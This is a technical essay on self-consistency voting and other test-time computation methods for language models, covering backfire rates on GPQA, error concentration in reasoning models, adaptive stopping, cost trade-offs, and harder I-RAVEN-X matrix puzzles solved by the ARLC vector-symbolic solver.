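The backfire rates are less alarming than they sound. When the vote over all 64 samples is wrong, accuracy on that question falls to zero, so with few exceptions a question counts as a backfire whenever the vote was wrong and at least one sample was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 questions, and 112 of them met this condition. A question with a single right sample out of 64 counts as much as one that lost 47 points. A high backfire rate is therefore almost inevitable on a test where a model's most common answer is usually wrong, and someone who only wants the best total score should still use the vote.

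The evidence for the average gain is weaker than the evidence for the backfire rate. Bahuguna explored 47 questions first and reserved the other 151 for testing predictions written down in advance. On those 151, voting backfired on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Llama's average still rose by about five points, but Qwen's stayed at 31.8%, so all of Qwen's gain came from the 47 explored first. Llama is a weak test case because its single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

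Voting can also lower the average itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested two models with a billion parameters or fewer on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared a vote over five samples with the model's most probable reply, and split the difference into two parts:

vote accuracy = single-reply accuracy + share of problems helped − share harmed

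Voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, depending on the model and the test. It helped on more problems than it harmed in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. The exception was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH-500, where voting helped on 4% of problems and harmed 7%, and accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In at least 80% of the harmful votes, the winning answer came from no more than two of the five samples. With so few votes for any answer, chance largely decides the winner, which is a different failure from a clear majority agreeing on a wrong answer.

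### Choosing which questions to vote on

If people could tell in advance which questions voting backfires on, they could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimated the possible benefit by using the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64. This gave scores of 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, which are too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to score the result. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates an achievable gain over a single sample of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

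Agreement between samples seems the obvious guide, and Wang and colleagues had found that it was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. On GPQA it was a poor one. The table groups the questions by the share of samples that gave the winning answer:

| Share of samples for the winner | Qwen: winner correct | Llama: winner correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
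| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama was right least often on the questions where its samples agreed most, although there were only 35 of these. Bahuguna tried a rule that took eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% agreed on it, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. The rule scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting over 64. None of the 22 variants did noticeably better.

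Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement failed to indicate correctness. Part of the reason is that agreement measures how concentrated the answers are, and they can be concentrated on a wrong option. Without the answer key, a question on which 80% of samples choose the right option looks the same as one on which 80% choose the same wrong option. GPQA's wrong options are deliberately plausible, so agreement on a wrong option should be common. This doesn't explain why Llama did slightly worse at high agreement than at low.

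The second signal was token entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads that probability over many. Bahuguna averaged the entropy over each reply, which for Qwen was about 600 tokens, only one of them the answer. The average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, while the answer token's own entropy was 0.0536. The average therefore measured how predictable the model's prose was and contained almost no information about its answer. With a rule based on this average, Qwen's accuracy on the 151 reserved questions was 31.8%, the same as with one sample or with 64 samples.

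Bahuguna then sampled Qwen again and measured its confidence in each answer by comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next best letter. Qwen was almost always certain. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next best. Over the whole test, 82.0% of correct samples were very confident, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones. But a voting rule has to compare samples for the same question, and within a single question there was no detectable difference. Presumably the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it happens to start.

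High agreement can also be a poor sign of correctness in larger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and this majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model's error rate over all GPQA cases was 52%, so high agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was right. These prompts did not ask for reasoning steps. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for steps reduced the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%, which suggests that agreement is more informative when the samples can differ in their reasoning. In a smaller check with Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that models from the two companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict,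 at least among the smaller models, so adding a second company's model would not provide fully independent votes.

### Voting with reasoning models

Bahuguna's results apply to two small models that were not trained to reason. An attempt to extend them to three reasoning models failed because one was unavailable and the other two often used up the output the budget allowed before giving an answer.

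Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, filled much of this gap with Qwen3, a family of models whose trained reasoning can be switched off without changing the weights. The 8-billion and 32-billion versions answered each question eight times in both modes. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

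Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 40, then C is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. A higher C makes it harder for the correct answer to win. For the 8-billion model, the averages were:

| Test | Possible answers | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 | 0.51 |
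| AIME | Open | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

C was higher with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes. The rise remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions on which both modes made errors. Without this restriction, harder questions might explain the rise, since a reasoning model fails only on those.

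So reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, which should make voting less useful, but it also makes errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models that Althoubi tested and 3.5 points for the four others, but it removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Reasoning models gain less from voting on an easy test mostly because they have fewer errors to correct.

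Althoubi also proposes the concentration of errors as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's result on agreement. This can't fully explain the result, because neither of Bahuguna's models had trained reasoning. On GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was right in fewer than half of its samples on 47% of questions with reasoning off and 34% with reasoning on, so reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

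*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that taking 15 samples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%. A second model picked the most consistent answer, replacing the plain vote count. Loo considers the gain too small for the price, but it eliminated four fifths of the errors, which could matter a lot where errors have serious consequences. There were so few errors to begin with that the result depends on a handful of problems.

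Voting has more room to help on harder tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained almost nine points from voting on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports 97.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a plain vote over 512 samples. Keeping only the samples in which the model was most confident raised this to as much as 99.9%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about one problem, and on another competition some versions of the filter scored about a point below the plain vote. Althoubi tested giving confident samples more weight without removing the others. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain one.

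### What a vote assumes

Voting is an inductive bias even though it uses no knowledge of chemistry, arithmetic or Raven's matrices. It selects the answer that appears most often among the samples, a criterion that doesn't come from the question. This relies on the assumption that a model's wrong answers vary more than its correct ones. That assumption is about the model and the test format, whereas disentangled prompting relies on an assumption about the puzzle.

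How much voting can help depends a good deal on the answer format, though people who choose the format probably don't intend that effect. In Althoubi's table, two wrong answers from the same model coincide 14% of the time on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, and 65% of the time on GPQA, which is multiple choice. With only three wrong options, this rate, C, can't average much below a third even if the model picks among them at random.

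*The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes an alternative to assuming that the most common answer is correct. A small model is trained to read several solutions and produce a final answer, which can match a minority of them. On four mathematics competitions, it scored three to seven points higher than voting when given solutions from a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. Unlike voting, this method requires training on problems with known answers.

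On Raven's matrices, voting added less than two points to GPT-4's score with disentangled prompts. In many of the remaining errors, GPT-4 probably chose the same wrong rule repeatedly, so more votes would only confirm the wrong answer. Disentangling the prompts helped far more because it gave the model information about the puzzle, which extra samples don't provide.

Voting is therefore a mild form of hidden bias. Every candidate answer comes from the model, and the same few lines of code work for any question with a short answer, including questions the programmer has never seen. A person still chooses the temperature and number of samples, and writes the code that decides which answers match. The score also reflects the model's most common answer, which can differ from the answer a user gets by asking once. Bahuguna's evidence suggests that asking once is more likely than voting to give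 the correct answer on most GPQA questions, but slightly less likely overall.

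## The cost of repeated queries

Disentangled prompting and self-consistency both require extra queries. With disentangled prompts, a Raven's puzzle takes three queries, one per attribute. If the program also samples each prompt seven times, it sends 3 × 7 = 21. Hersche and colleagues report these scores on their 500 puzzles:

| Set-up | Queries per puzzle | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
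| Entangled | 1 | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Disentangled | 3 | 91.4% | 83.2% |
| Disentangled, with a vote | 21 | 93.2% | 84.8% |

With GPT-4, splitting took two more queries per puzzle and raised accuracy by 16.6 points, while voting took another 18 and added 1.8 points. Llama gained 4.2 points from splitting and 1.6 from voting. Over the whole test, GPT-4 solved 83 more puzzles with splitting, which took 1,000 more queries, or about 12 for each additional puzzle. Voting took another 9,000 queries for nine more puzzles, or 1,000 each. For Llama, each additional puzzle took about 48 queries with splitting and 1,125 with voting. The gains from voting are small enough that chance may account for part of them.

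The follow-up paper suggests that the entangled scores come from seven queries per puzzle. If so, GPT-4 scored 16.6 points higher with three disentangled queries than with seven entangled ones, so the gain can't come from making more queries.

Adding 16 solved puzzles to each of the 21 prompts lengthened every prompt from three rows of numbers to 51, but Llama gave only one more correct answer.

### Queries, tokens and waiting time

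The number of queries is only a rough guide to cost, because providers usually charge by the token. In the earlier example puzzle, the entangled prompt has about 210 characters and the three disentangled prompts have about 350 in total. Both versions contain the same puzzle numbers in different formats, and only the instructions and row labels repeat. The three disentangled prompts therefore use about 1.7 times as much text as the single entangled prompt, and 21 queries use about 12 times as much.

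Output usually costs more per token than input. *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In the Raven's experiment with GPT-4, output was a small part of the cost because each reply was only one or three numbers. With chain-of-thought prompts, every sample contains a full line of reasoning, so the cost of voting rises almost in proportion to the number of samples.

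Reasoning models show how misleading a count of queries can be. At its high setting, o3-mini solved 92.6% of the puzzles with one query each, but wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per puzzle. GPT-4's 21 queries contained about 2,500 characters in total, so they can't have used many more than 2,500 tokens. By number of queries o3-mini was much cheaper, and by number of tokens it was much more expensive. (The two models also had different prices per token, so neither count settles which cost more money.)

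The 21 queries don't depend on each other's answers, so a program can send them all at once and wait only for the slowest, if the provider has enough capacity. Least-to-most prompting can't do this because each query includes earlier answers. A list of 12 words takes one query for the split and then 12 more in sequence. On a single laptop, parallel samples share the same processor, so voting may take more time as well as more tokens.

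### Human effort

The Raven's experiment also took human work that query and token counts leave out. People chose the three attributes, decided to treat them separately, worded the prompts for each model and wrote code to match the answers to the candidates. They also searched for the best temperature on 50 I-RAVEN puzzles. If they used the full 21 queries per puzzle, testing each temperature took 1,050 queries per model.

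Fifty puzzles are too few to tune the temperatures precisely. One puzzle changes the score by two percentage points, which is more than the whole gain from voting on the main test. The chosen temperatures may therefore be no better than nearby values, and the search probably did little to raise the voting scores.

Human work is mostly a one-off cost, while queries cost money for every puzzle:

cost per puzzle = H / M + q × c

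Here H is the cost of the human work, M the number of puzzles, q the number of queries per puzzle and c the price of a query. Suppose the human work costs $500 and a query costs a tenth of a cent. With 500 puzzles, the human work costs $1 per puzzle and 21 queries cost about two cents. With five million puzzles, the human work costs only a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. A company with a large, uniform task therefore has good reason to pay someone to find the right split.

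This calculation doesn't measure how much of the solution came from a person. Every puzzle's solution relies on the independence assumption, whether there are 500 puzzles or five million. Someone who knows how I-RAVEN's generator works could probably write the split in an hour, so the hours spent are also a poor measure of its value. Someone also has to redo the work when the task changes.

### Small gains near the ceiling

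Extra samples can't add much when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smaller model, gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 with 15 samples, 1.2 of them with the first three. Token use grew almost linearly, so the 12 samples that added the last 0.4 points used about four times as many tokens as the first three.

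These results come from small tests. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so its gain of 0.4 points is a single question. Loo sensibly recommends taking multiple samples only for problems that a model often gets wrong in one attempt, but both benchmarks were too easy to show how much voting would help on such problems.

Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and attributes this to occasional wrong lines of reasoning. These would hardly affect a plain vote, because two or three wrong answers can't outvote 17 right ones. But Loo used a second model to pick the answers, and it had more text to read with every added sample, so the decline may be due more to that model than to self-consistency. With so few questions, the decline may also be chance.

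Taking too few samples can also waste money. Yang, Jia and colleagues compared one GPT-4o reply at temperature 0 with a vote over three replies at temperature 0.7. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the cost of running the full set rose from $1.92 to $5.71 and accuracy fell from 87.2% to 87.0%. On GPQA, the cost rose from $2.28 to $6.75 and accuracy fell from 43.9% to 41.4%. The higher temperature may account for some of the loss. A vote over three replies also gives little protection against errors, since no answer wins if all three differ.

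### Repaired and spoiled answers

Whether a vote is worth its price depends on how many answers it changes, and in which direction. The following table gives the full counts from Yang and colleagues, in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, for two small models, each in a full version and one compressed to four bits per weight. "Repaired" answers are those that a vote over five samples corrected, and "spoiled" answers are those that it made wrong:

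| Model | Test | Single reply | Repaired | Spoiled | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, compressed | GSM8K | 20.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | 37.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, compressed | GSM8K | 15.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, compressed | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
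| Gemma-3-1B | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, compressed | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

On GSM8K, voting with the full version of Qwen corrected 24 wrong answers but made 21 correct answers wrong, so it solved three more problems out of 200 with five times the computation. On average, Qwen's five samples contained 3.8 different answers, and the winning answer got 42% of the votes. Gemma's samples agreed more, with 58% of the votes for the winning answer, and voting made fewer of its correct answers wrong. In 42% to 67% of the cases where voting made a correct answer wrong, depending on the model, at least one of the five samples had the correct answer but lost the vote.

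A program that knew in advance which answers a vote would repair could vote only on those. For compressed Qwen on MATH-500, it would reach 12.5% + 4.0% = 16.5%, compared with 9.5% for voting every time. Yang and colleagues measure the computation in replies per question:

C = 1 + (N − 1)p

N is the number of votes, p is the share of questions put to a vote, and the first reply counts as one of the votes. With N = 5 and p = 0.04, C is 1.16, less than a quarter of the five replies needed for voting on every question.

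### Deciding when to vote

No real program has this information, so Yang and colleagues built a "gate" that estimates from the first reply whether a vote would help. If the estimate reaches a threshold τ, the program takes a vote, and otherwise it returns the first reply.

The simplest gate uses the model's confidence. At each token, it takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and then averages the gaps over the reply. A small average gap leads to a vote. A second version uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to combine 12 numbers. Four describe the first reply, including its length and average gap, and eight are counts from the prompt, such as words, digits and commas. The researchers trained it on questions for which they knew whether voting had repaired the answer. They then chose τ by this rule:

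maximize the share of questions without a vote, subject to accuracy ≥ 98% of the accuracy of always voting

The following table combines both tests. The gate's accuracies are estimates from the share of voting accuracy that it kept:

| Model | Single reply | Always vote | Gate | Replies per question with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5% | 30.0% | 29.4% | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, compressed | 16.5% | 17.0% | 16.8% | 1.03 |
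| Gemma-3-1B | 30.0% | 36.3% | 35.8% | 3.21 |
| Gemma-3-1B, compressed | 12.5% | 14.8% | 14.5% | 2.68 |

The gates used 36% to 79% less computation than generating five replies to every question. The largest savings are less impressive because they came from Qwen, where voting added only 0.5 to 1.5 points and always returning the first reply would have used even less computation. For the full version of Gemma, where voting helped most, the gate kept nearly all of the gain but used almost two thirds of the computation.

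The accuracy figures are also uncertain. The gates kept about 98% of the voting accuracy, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals fall between 76% and 86%, and the researchers chose τ on the same questions they used for the final scores. Their experiment drew five fresh samples for each vote. A program that did the same couldn't count the first reply as a vote, so it would save 25% to 79%. Yang and colleagues did not measure waiting time or energy. To set up a gate, someone also has to supply questions with known answers, 400 per model in this case.

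### Stopping early

Another way to save queries is to begin a vote and stop when the winner seems clear. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, call this "Adaptive-Consistency". It works as follows:

1. Draw one sample and add its answer to the count.
2. Take the number of votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
3. Calculate how likely it is that the model really gives the leading answer more often than the runner-up.
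4. If this probability exceeds 0.95, or the program has drawn 40 samples, return the leading answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 3 considers only the samples that gave one of the two top answers. Let x be the leading answer's true share of such samples. If every value of x was equally plausible beforehand, then

P(x > 0.5) = ∫₀.₅¹ x^v₁ (1 − x)^v₂ dx / ∫₀¹ x^v₁ (1 − x)^v₂ dx

Suppose ten samples split 8, 1 and 1 between three answers. With v₁ = 8 and v₂ = 1, the probability is 98.9%, so the program stops. If they split 4, 4 and 2, the probability is 50% and sampling continues. The program also stops if the first four answers are identical, because the probability is then 96.9%. The leading answer needs six votes for the program to stop if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

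Aggarwal and colleagues compared the rule with a fixed number of samples on 17 tests. These are the averages for three kinds of task, where the fixed number was 40:

| Tasks | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, early stopping | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2% | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| Common sense | 66.0% | 65.8% | 15.8 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 72.8% | 72.8% | 13.1 |

The largest saving was on a test of true-or-false expressions, where the rule needed 7.9 times fewer samples without losing accuracy. It also saved more samples with stronger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed ten on average, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, needed 21.7. The calculation in step 3 adds only a fraction of a millisecond.

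The rule estimates whether more samples would change the winning answer, not whether that answer is correct. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the program stops after four samples with the wrong answer. A full vote would have returned the same answer after ten times as many samples.

Savings are smaller on hard questions, where samples disagree more. On GPQA, where it did not improve accuracy, Bahuguna's agreement rule used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, which is still only 63% and 71% as many as always drawing 64.

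The Raven's experiment could have used fewer queries without changing any result. A vote over seven samples is settled once four agree, because the other three can't outvote them. If the first four answers agreed for every attribute, 12 queries would give the same result as 21. This would probably happen often, since GPT-4 made hardly any errors outside arithmetic. Checking after each sample would take longer, because the program couldn't send all the queries at once. Sending four queries for each attribute first, and the other three only if needed, would be a reasonable compromise.

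### More samples or a longer chain

The same tokens can also pay for one longer line of reasoning. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared the two options with five open-weight models. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine separate replies. In the sequential version, it wrote the same number of replies one after another and could read and correct its earlier attempts. Both versions ended with a vote. The sequential one scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, and these are the results for six replies:

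| Model | AIME 2025, parallel | AIME 2025, sequential | GPQA, parallel | GPQA, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.0% | 76.7% | 68.2% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 43.3% | 63.3% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

The comparison may favor the sequential version, because each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a competition problem can't finish it in any of the parallel replies, but it can continue its work from one sequential reply to the next. With the plain vote over 512 samples described earlier, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.0% on the same competition, so something other than voting probably lowered the parallel scores.

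*Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) tested small models that read images as well as text. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per reply added 3.7 points, while doubling the number of replies from 8 to 16 added 0.15. Many replies had contained valid reasoning but ended before reaching an answer.

Sharma and Chopra's experiment also equalizes only the number of tokens the models may write. In the sequential setup, the model must process its earlier replies as input, which raises the cost, and six replies in sequence take about six times as long as six in parallel.

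Other results favor parallel samples once a model has enough tokens to finish its reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares several parallel lines of reasoning with a single line that a program forces to continue, for instance by telling the model to wait and think more. In tests on small versions of DeepSeek's R1, with 16,000 tokens in total, the parallel method was about 22% more accurate than the forced one. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while a model trained to combine parallel chains continued to improve.

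Some tasks need a long chain of thought regardless of the token budget. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on long tasks in which every step builds on the last. Voting over short replies that together used as many tokens as a chain of thought helped only slightly, and accuracy remained far below the chain's. This fits the theory of serial computation from earlier, because separate samples can't pass intermediate results to each other. It therefore seems most sensible to give a model enough tokens to finish its reasoning before drawing more samples.

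### A stronger model asked once

Extra samples also compete with a better model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, a different team from the one that built the gate, made this comparison in dollars and counted every call. On 60 competition mathematics problems, they compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap reasoning model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

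| Set-up | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one reply | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, vote over three | 83.3% | $0.144 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, picks one of its three replies | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one reply | 95.0% | $0.103 |

At these prices, asking the stronger model once was cheaper and more accurate than asking the cheap one three times. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, so voting then costs $0.072 and is a reasonable choice for someone who can accept more errors. Letting the model pick among its own replies solved two more problems than voting. Across all five cheap models, that advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

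Programming problems come with a few public examples of correct input and output, so code can test each candidate program on them. The same researchers had five cheap models write three programs for each of 100 problems. In 457 of the 500 cases, at least one of the three programs was correct. When the models chose among their own programs, they submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, often because they returned no usable choice. Code that picked the program that passed the most public examples found a correct one in 453 cases and saved 12% to 49% of the cost. As with the split in Raven's puzzles, using a little knowledge of the task helped more than making additional queries. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of the 100 problems with one reply each, at about a cent per problem, so choosing the right model was the best use of money on this test.

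## Larger matrices and a solver with explicit structure

Disentangled prompts rely on each attribute in a puzzle following its own rule. Testing a model on harder puzzles that keep this property can show which parts of the task the prompts leave to the model. Hersche and colleagues did this with a new set of puzzles, I-RAVEN-X. They also compared the language models with ARLC, a small solver with addition built in.

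### Ten columns and values up to 1,000

I-RAVEN-X keeps the three attributes, the four rules and the method for producing wrong candidates. It adds settings for the number of columns, g, and the range of attribute values, m. Each attribute takes whole-number values from 0 to m − 1. Hersche and colleagues set g to 10 and tested ranges of 50, 100 and 1,000. In the original puzzles, g is 3 and the attributes have five to ten values.

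The constant and progression rules work as before, but across ten values. Under the arithmetic rule, the last value is the sum of the other nine, or the first value minus the next eight. The distribute-three rule becomes "distribute-n", where the first row has ten different values and each later row shifts them circularly.

Longer rows should make the constant and progression rules easier to recognize, since the last row alone now has nine visible values. Arithmetic gets harder because the rule involves so many numbers. GPT-4 failed on this colour puzzle:

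```
row 1: 769, 667, 0, 4, 2, 20, 63, 3, 5, 5
row 2: 848, 0, 0, 0, 387, 2, 106, 7, 308, 38
row 3: 611, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 551, 0, ?
```

In both complete rows, the last value equals the first minus the values between them. The answer is therefore 611 − 2 − 551 = 58, but GPT-4 answered 352.

### How far the scores fall

Both language models received disentangled prompts and voted over seven samples per attribute:

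| | Original, 3×3 | 3×10, range 50 | 3×10, range 100 | 3×10, range 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, puzzles solved | 93.2% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic values right | 73.6% | 30.4% | 25.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3 70B, puzzles solved | 85.0% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3 70B, arithmetic values right | 45.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

It may seem odd that GPT-4 can still solve three quarters of the puzzles while getting almost no arithmetic right. The explanation is the same as for Llama on the original puzzles, and here it can be made exact, because the generator gives every permitted rule the same chance. Size and colour each follow the arithmetic rule in a quarter of the puzzles, and shape never does. Suppose a solver gets all other rules right and a share a of the arithmetic values. Suppose also that a wrong value always leads to a tie, which the code resolves correctly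 half the time. The expected score is then

score = (3/4 + 1/4 · (a + (1 − a)/2))² = ((7 + a)/8)²

For a = 0, the formula gives 76.6%, so a solver that got every arithmetic value wrong would score as well as GPT-4 did at range 1,000. With GPT-4's actual arithmetic accuracy of 8.4% at that range, the formula gives 78.4%, and with its 30.4% at range 50, it gives 83.4%. Both are within two points of the real scores. Llama's scores are all at or slightly below 76.6%. The share of puzzles solved is therefore a poor measure of the decline, and the arithmetic rows of the table are much more informative.

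Both the grid and the range of values grow between the table's first and second columns. After that only the range grows, and GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy still falls from 30.4% to 8.4%. Hersche and colleagues report no results for a 3×3 grid with large values or a 3×10 grid with single digits, so it isn't clear how much of the drop between the first two columns comes from the longer rows.

The independence assumption also holds for I-RAVEN-X, so the split still applies. But within each query, the model has to recognize the rule and apply it without help. I-RAVEN-X requires more of this work than the original puzzles, with no additional help from the person, and the model couldn't do the extra work. On the original puzzles, the split raised GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy from 27.1% to 73.6%, mostly by making the task small enough for the arithmetic GPT-4 could already do rather than by repairing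 the weakness.

### Recognizing the rule and doing the sum

Hersche and colleagues conclude that language models are weak at both understanding and executing arithmetic rules. Their figures don't separate the two, and the example suggests that execution is not always the problem, because the final step is easy when six of the eight numbers to subtract in the last row are zeros. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama-3 70B got 100% of simple two-number additions and subtractions right. The same model got 0.4% of the arithmetic values right at range 1,000, so an inability to add or subtract two numbers can't explain that low score.

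However, recognizing this rule also takes arithmetic. To notice that the first row is a subtraction, a solver has to try combining nine numbers and find that the result is 5, whereas the same check in a 3×3 puzzle takes one small sum.

Sums of many numbers are hard for small models even when the prompt writes them out in full. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters, including a Llama-3 model, sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. Accuracy fell steeply as more numbers were added. They attribute the drop to models writing the leftmost digit first, although carrying starts from the right. To choose the hundreds digit, the models seem to consider the tens column but not the units. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units, and a model that ignores them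 has to guess.

With two numbers, a column can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 is ambiguous. If each total is equally likely, the shortcut gets the first digit right in (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of cases. Google's Gemma-7B got 97.1%. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible totals are ambiguous, which lowers the prediction to 87.8%. The same calculation for nine numbers gives 61%. The sums in I-RAVEN-X are easier because many of the numbers are small or zero, but the models also have to discover that they should be adding.

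The prompt made this harder for GPT-4 by including the instruction "Only return the missing numbers!" This kept GPT-4 from writing down partial sums, as step-by-step prompts let a model do. On these matrices, Hersche and colleagues tried neither stating the rule in the prompt nor letting the model write out its working. Those two variations would show what went wrong.

### Numbers as vectors

*Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduced ARLC, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness. "Abductive" means that it looks for the rule that best explains the observations. ARLC is "neuro-symbolic", meaning that it learns by adjusting weights, as neural networks do, but works with explicit rules. Like the language models, it receives the correct attribute values from the data set's files and handles each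 attribute separately.

ARLC first turns each value into a vector, here a list of 1,024 zeros and ones. The list has four blocks of 256 places, each containing a single 1. For the value 1, the program chooses the four positions at random. For any other value v, it multiplies each of these positions by v, wrapping around to the start of the block if the result goes past the end.

A smaller version with two blocks of ten places is easier to follow. If the value 1 has its ones at positions 3 and 7, the codes are:

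| Value | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

An operation called binding, written ⊗, adds the positions in each block. Binding the codes for 2 and 3 gives 6 + 9 = 15, which wraps round to 5, and 4 + 1 = 5. The result is the code for 5. The general rule, with z(v) as the vector for v, is

z(v₁) ⊗ z(v₂) = z(v₁ + v₂)

Unbinding, written ⊘, subtracts in the same way. ARLC therefore never has to learn addition, because it follows from how the designers chose to write numbers. (With blocks of 256 places, the codes repeat every 256 values, so 58 and 314 would look the same. Either the larger puzzles used longer blocks, or this rarely mattered because ARLC only has to find the closest candidate.)

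The vectors have two advantages over ordinary numbers, which can also be added. First, they can represent uncertainty. If a blurred figure has colour 4 with 70% probability and colour 5 with 30%, its vector is a weighted mixture of the two codes. Binding this mixture to the code for 2 gives 70% of the code for 6 and 30% of the code for 7 in a single operation. Second, weighted mixtures can change gradually, which makes it possible to learn the rules.

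### Filling in the template

Every rule in ARLC has the same form:

(c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ … ⊗ c₆) ⊘ (c₇ ⊗ c₈ ⊗ … ⊗ c₁₂)

In ordinary arithmetic, this means adding six numbers and subtracting six others. Let x₁ and x₂ be the first two values in the row that ARLC is completing, and o₁, o₂ and o₃ the values of another complete row. The slots that a rule doesn't need contain a neutral vector, which adds zero. The rules of the original puzzles then look like this:

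| Rule | Predicted third value |
|---|---|
| Constant | x₁ |
| Progression | x₂ + x₂ − x₁ |
| Arithmetic | x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ |
| Distribute three | o₁ + o₂ + o₃ − x₁ − x₂ |

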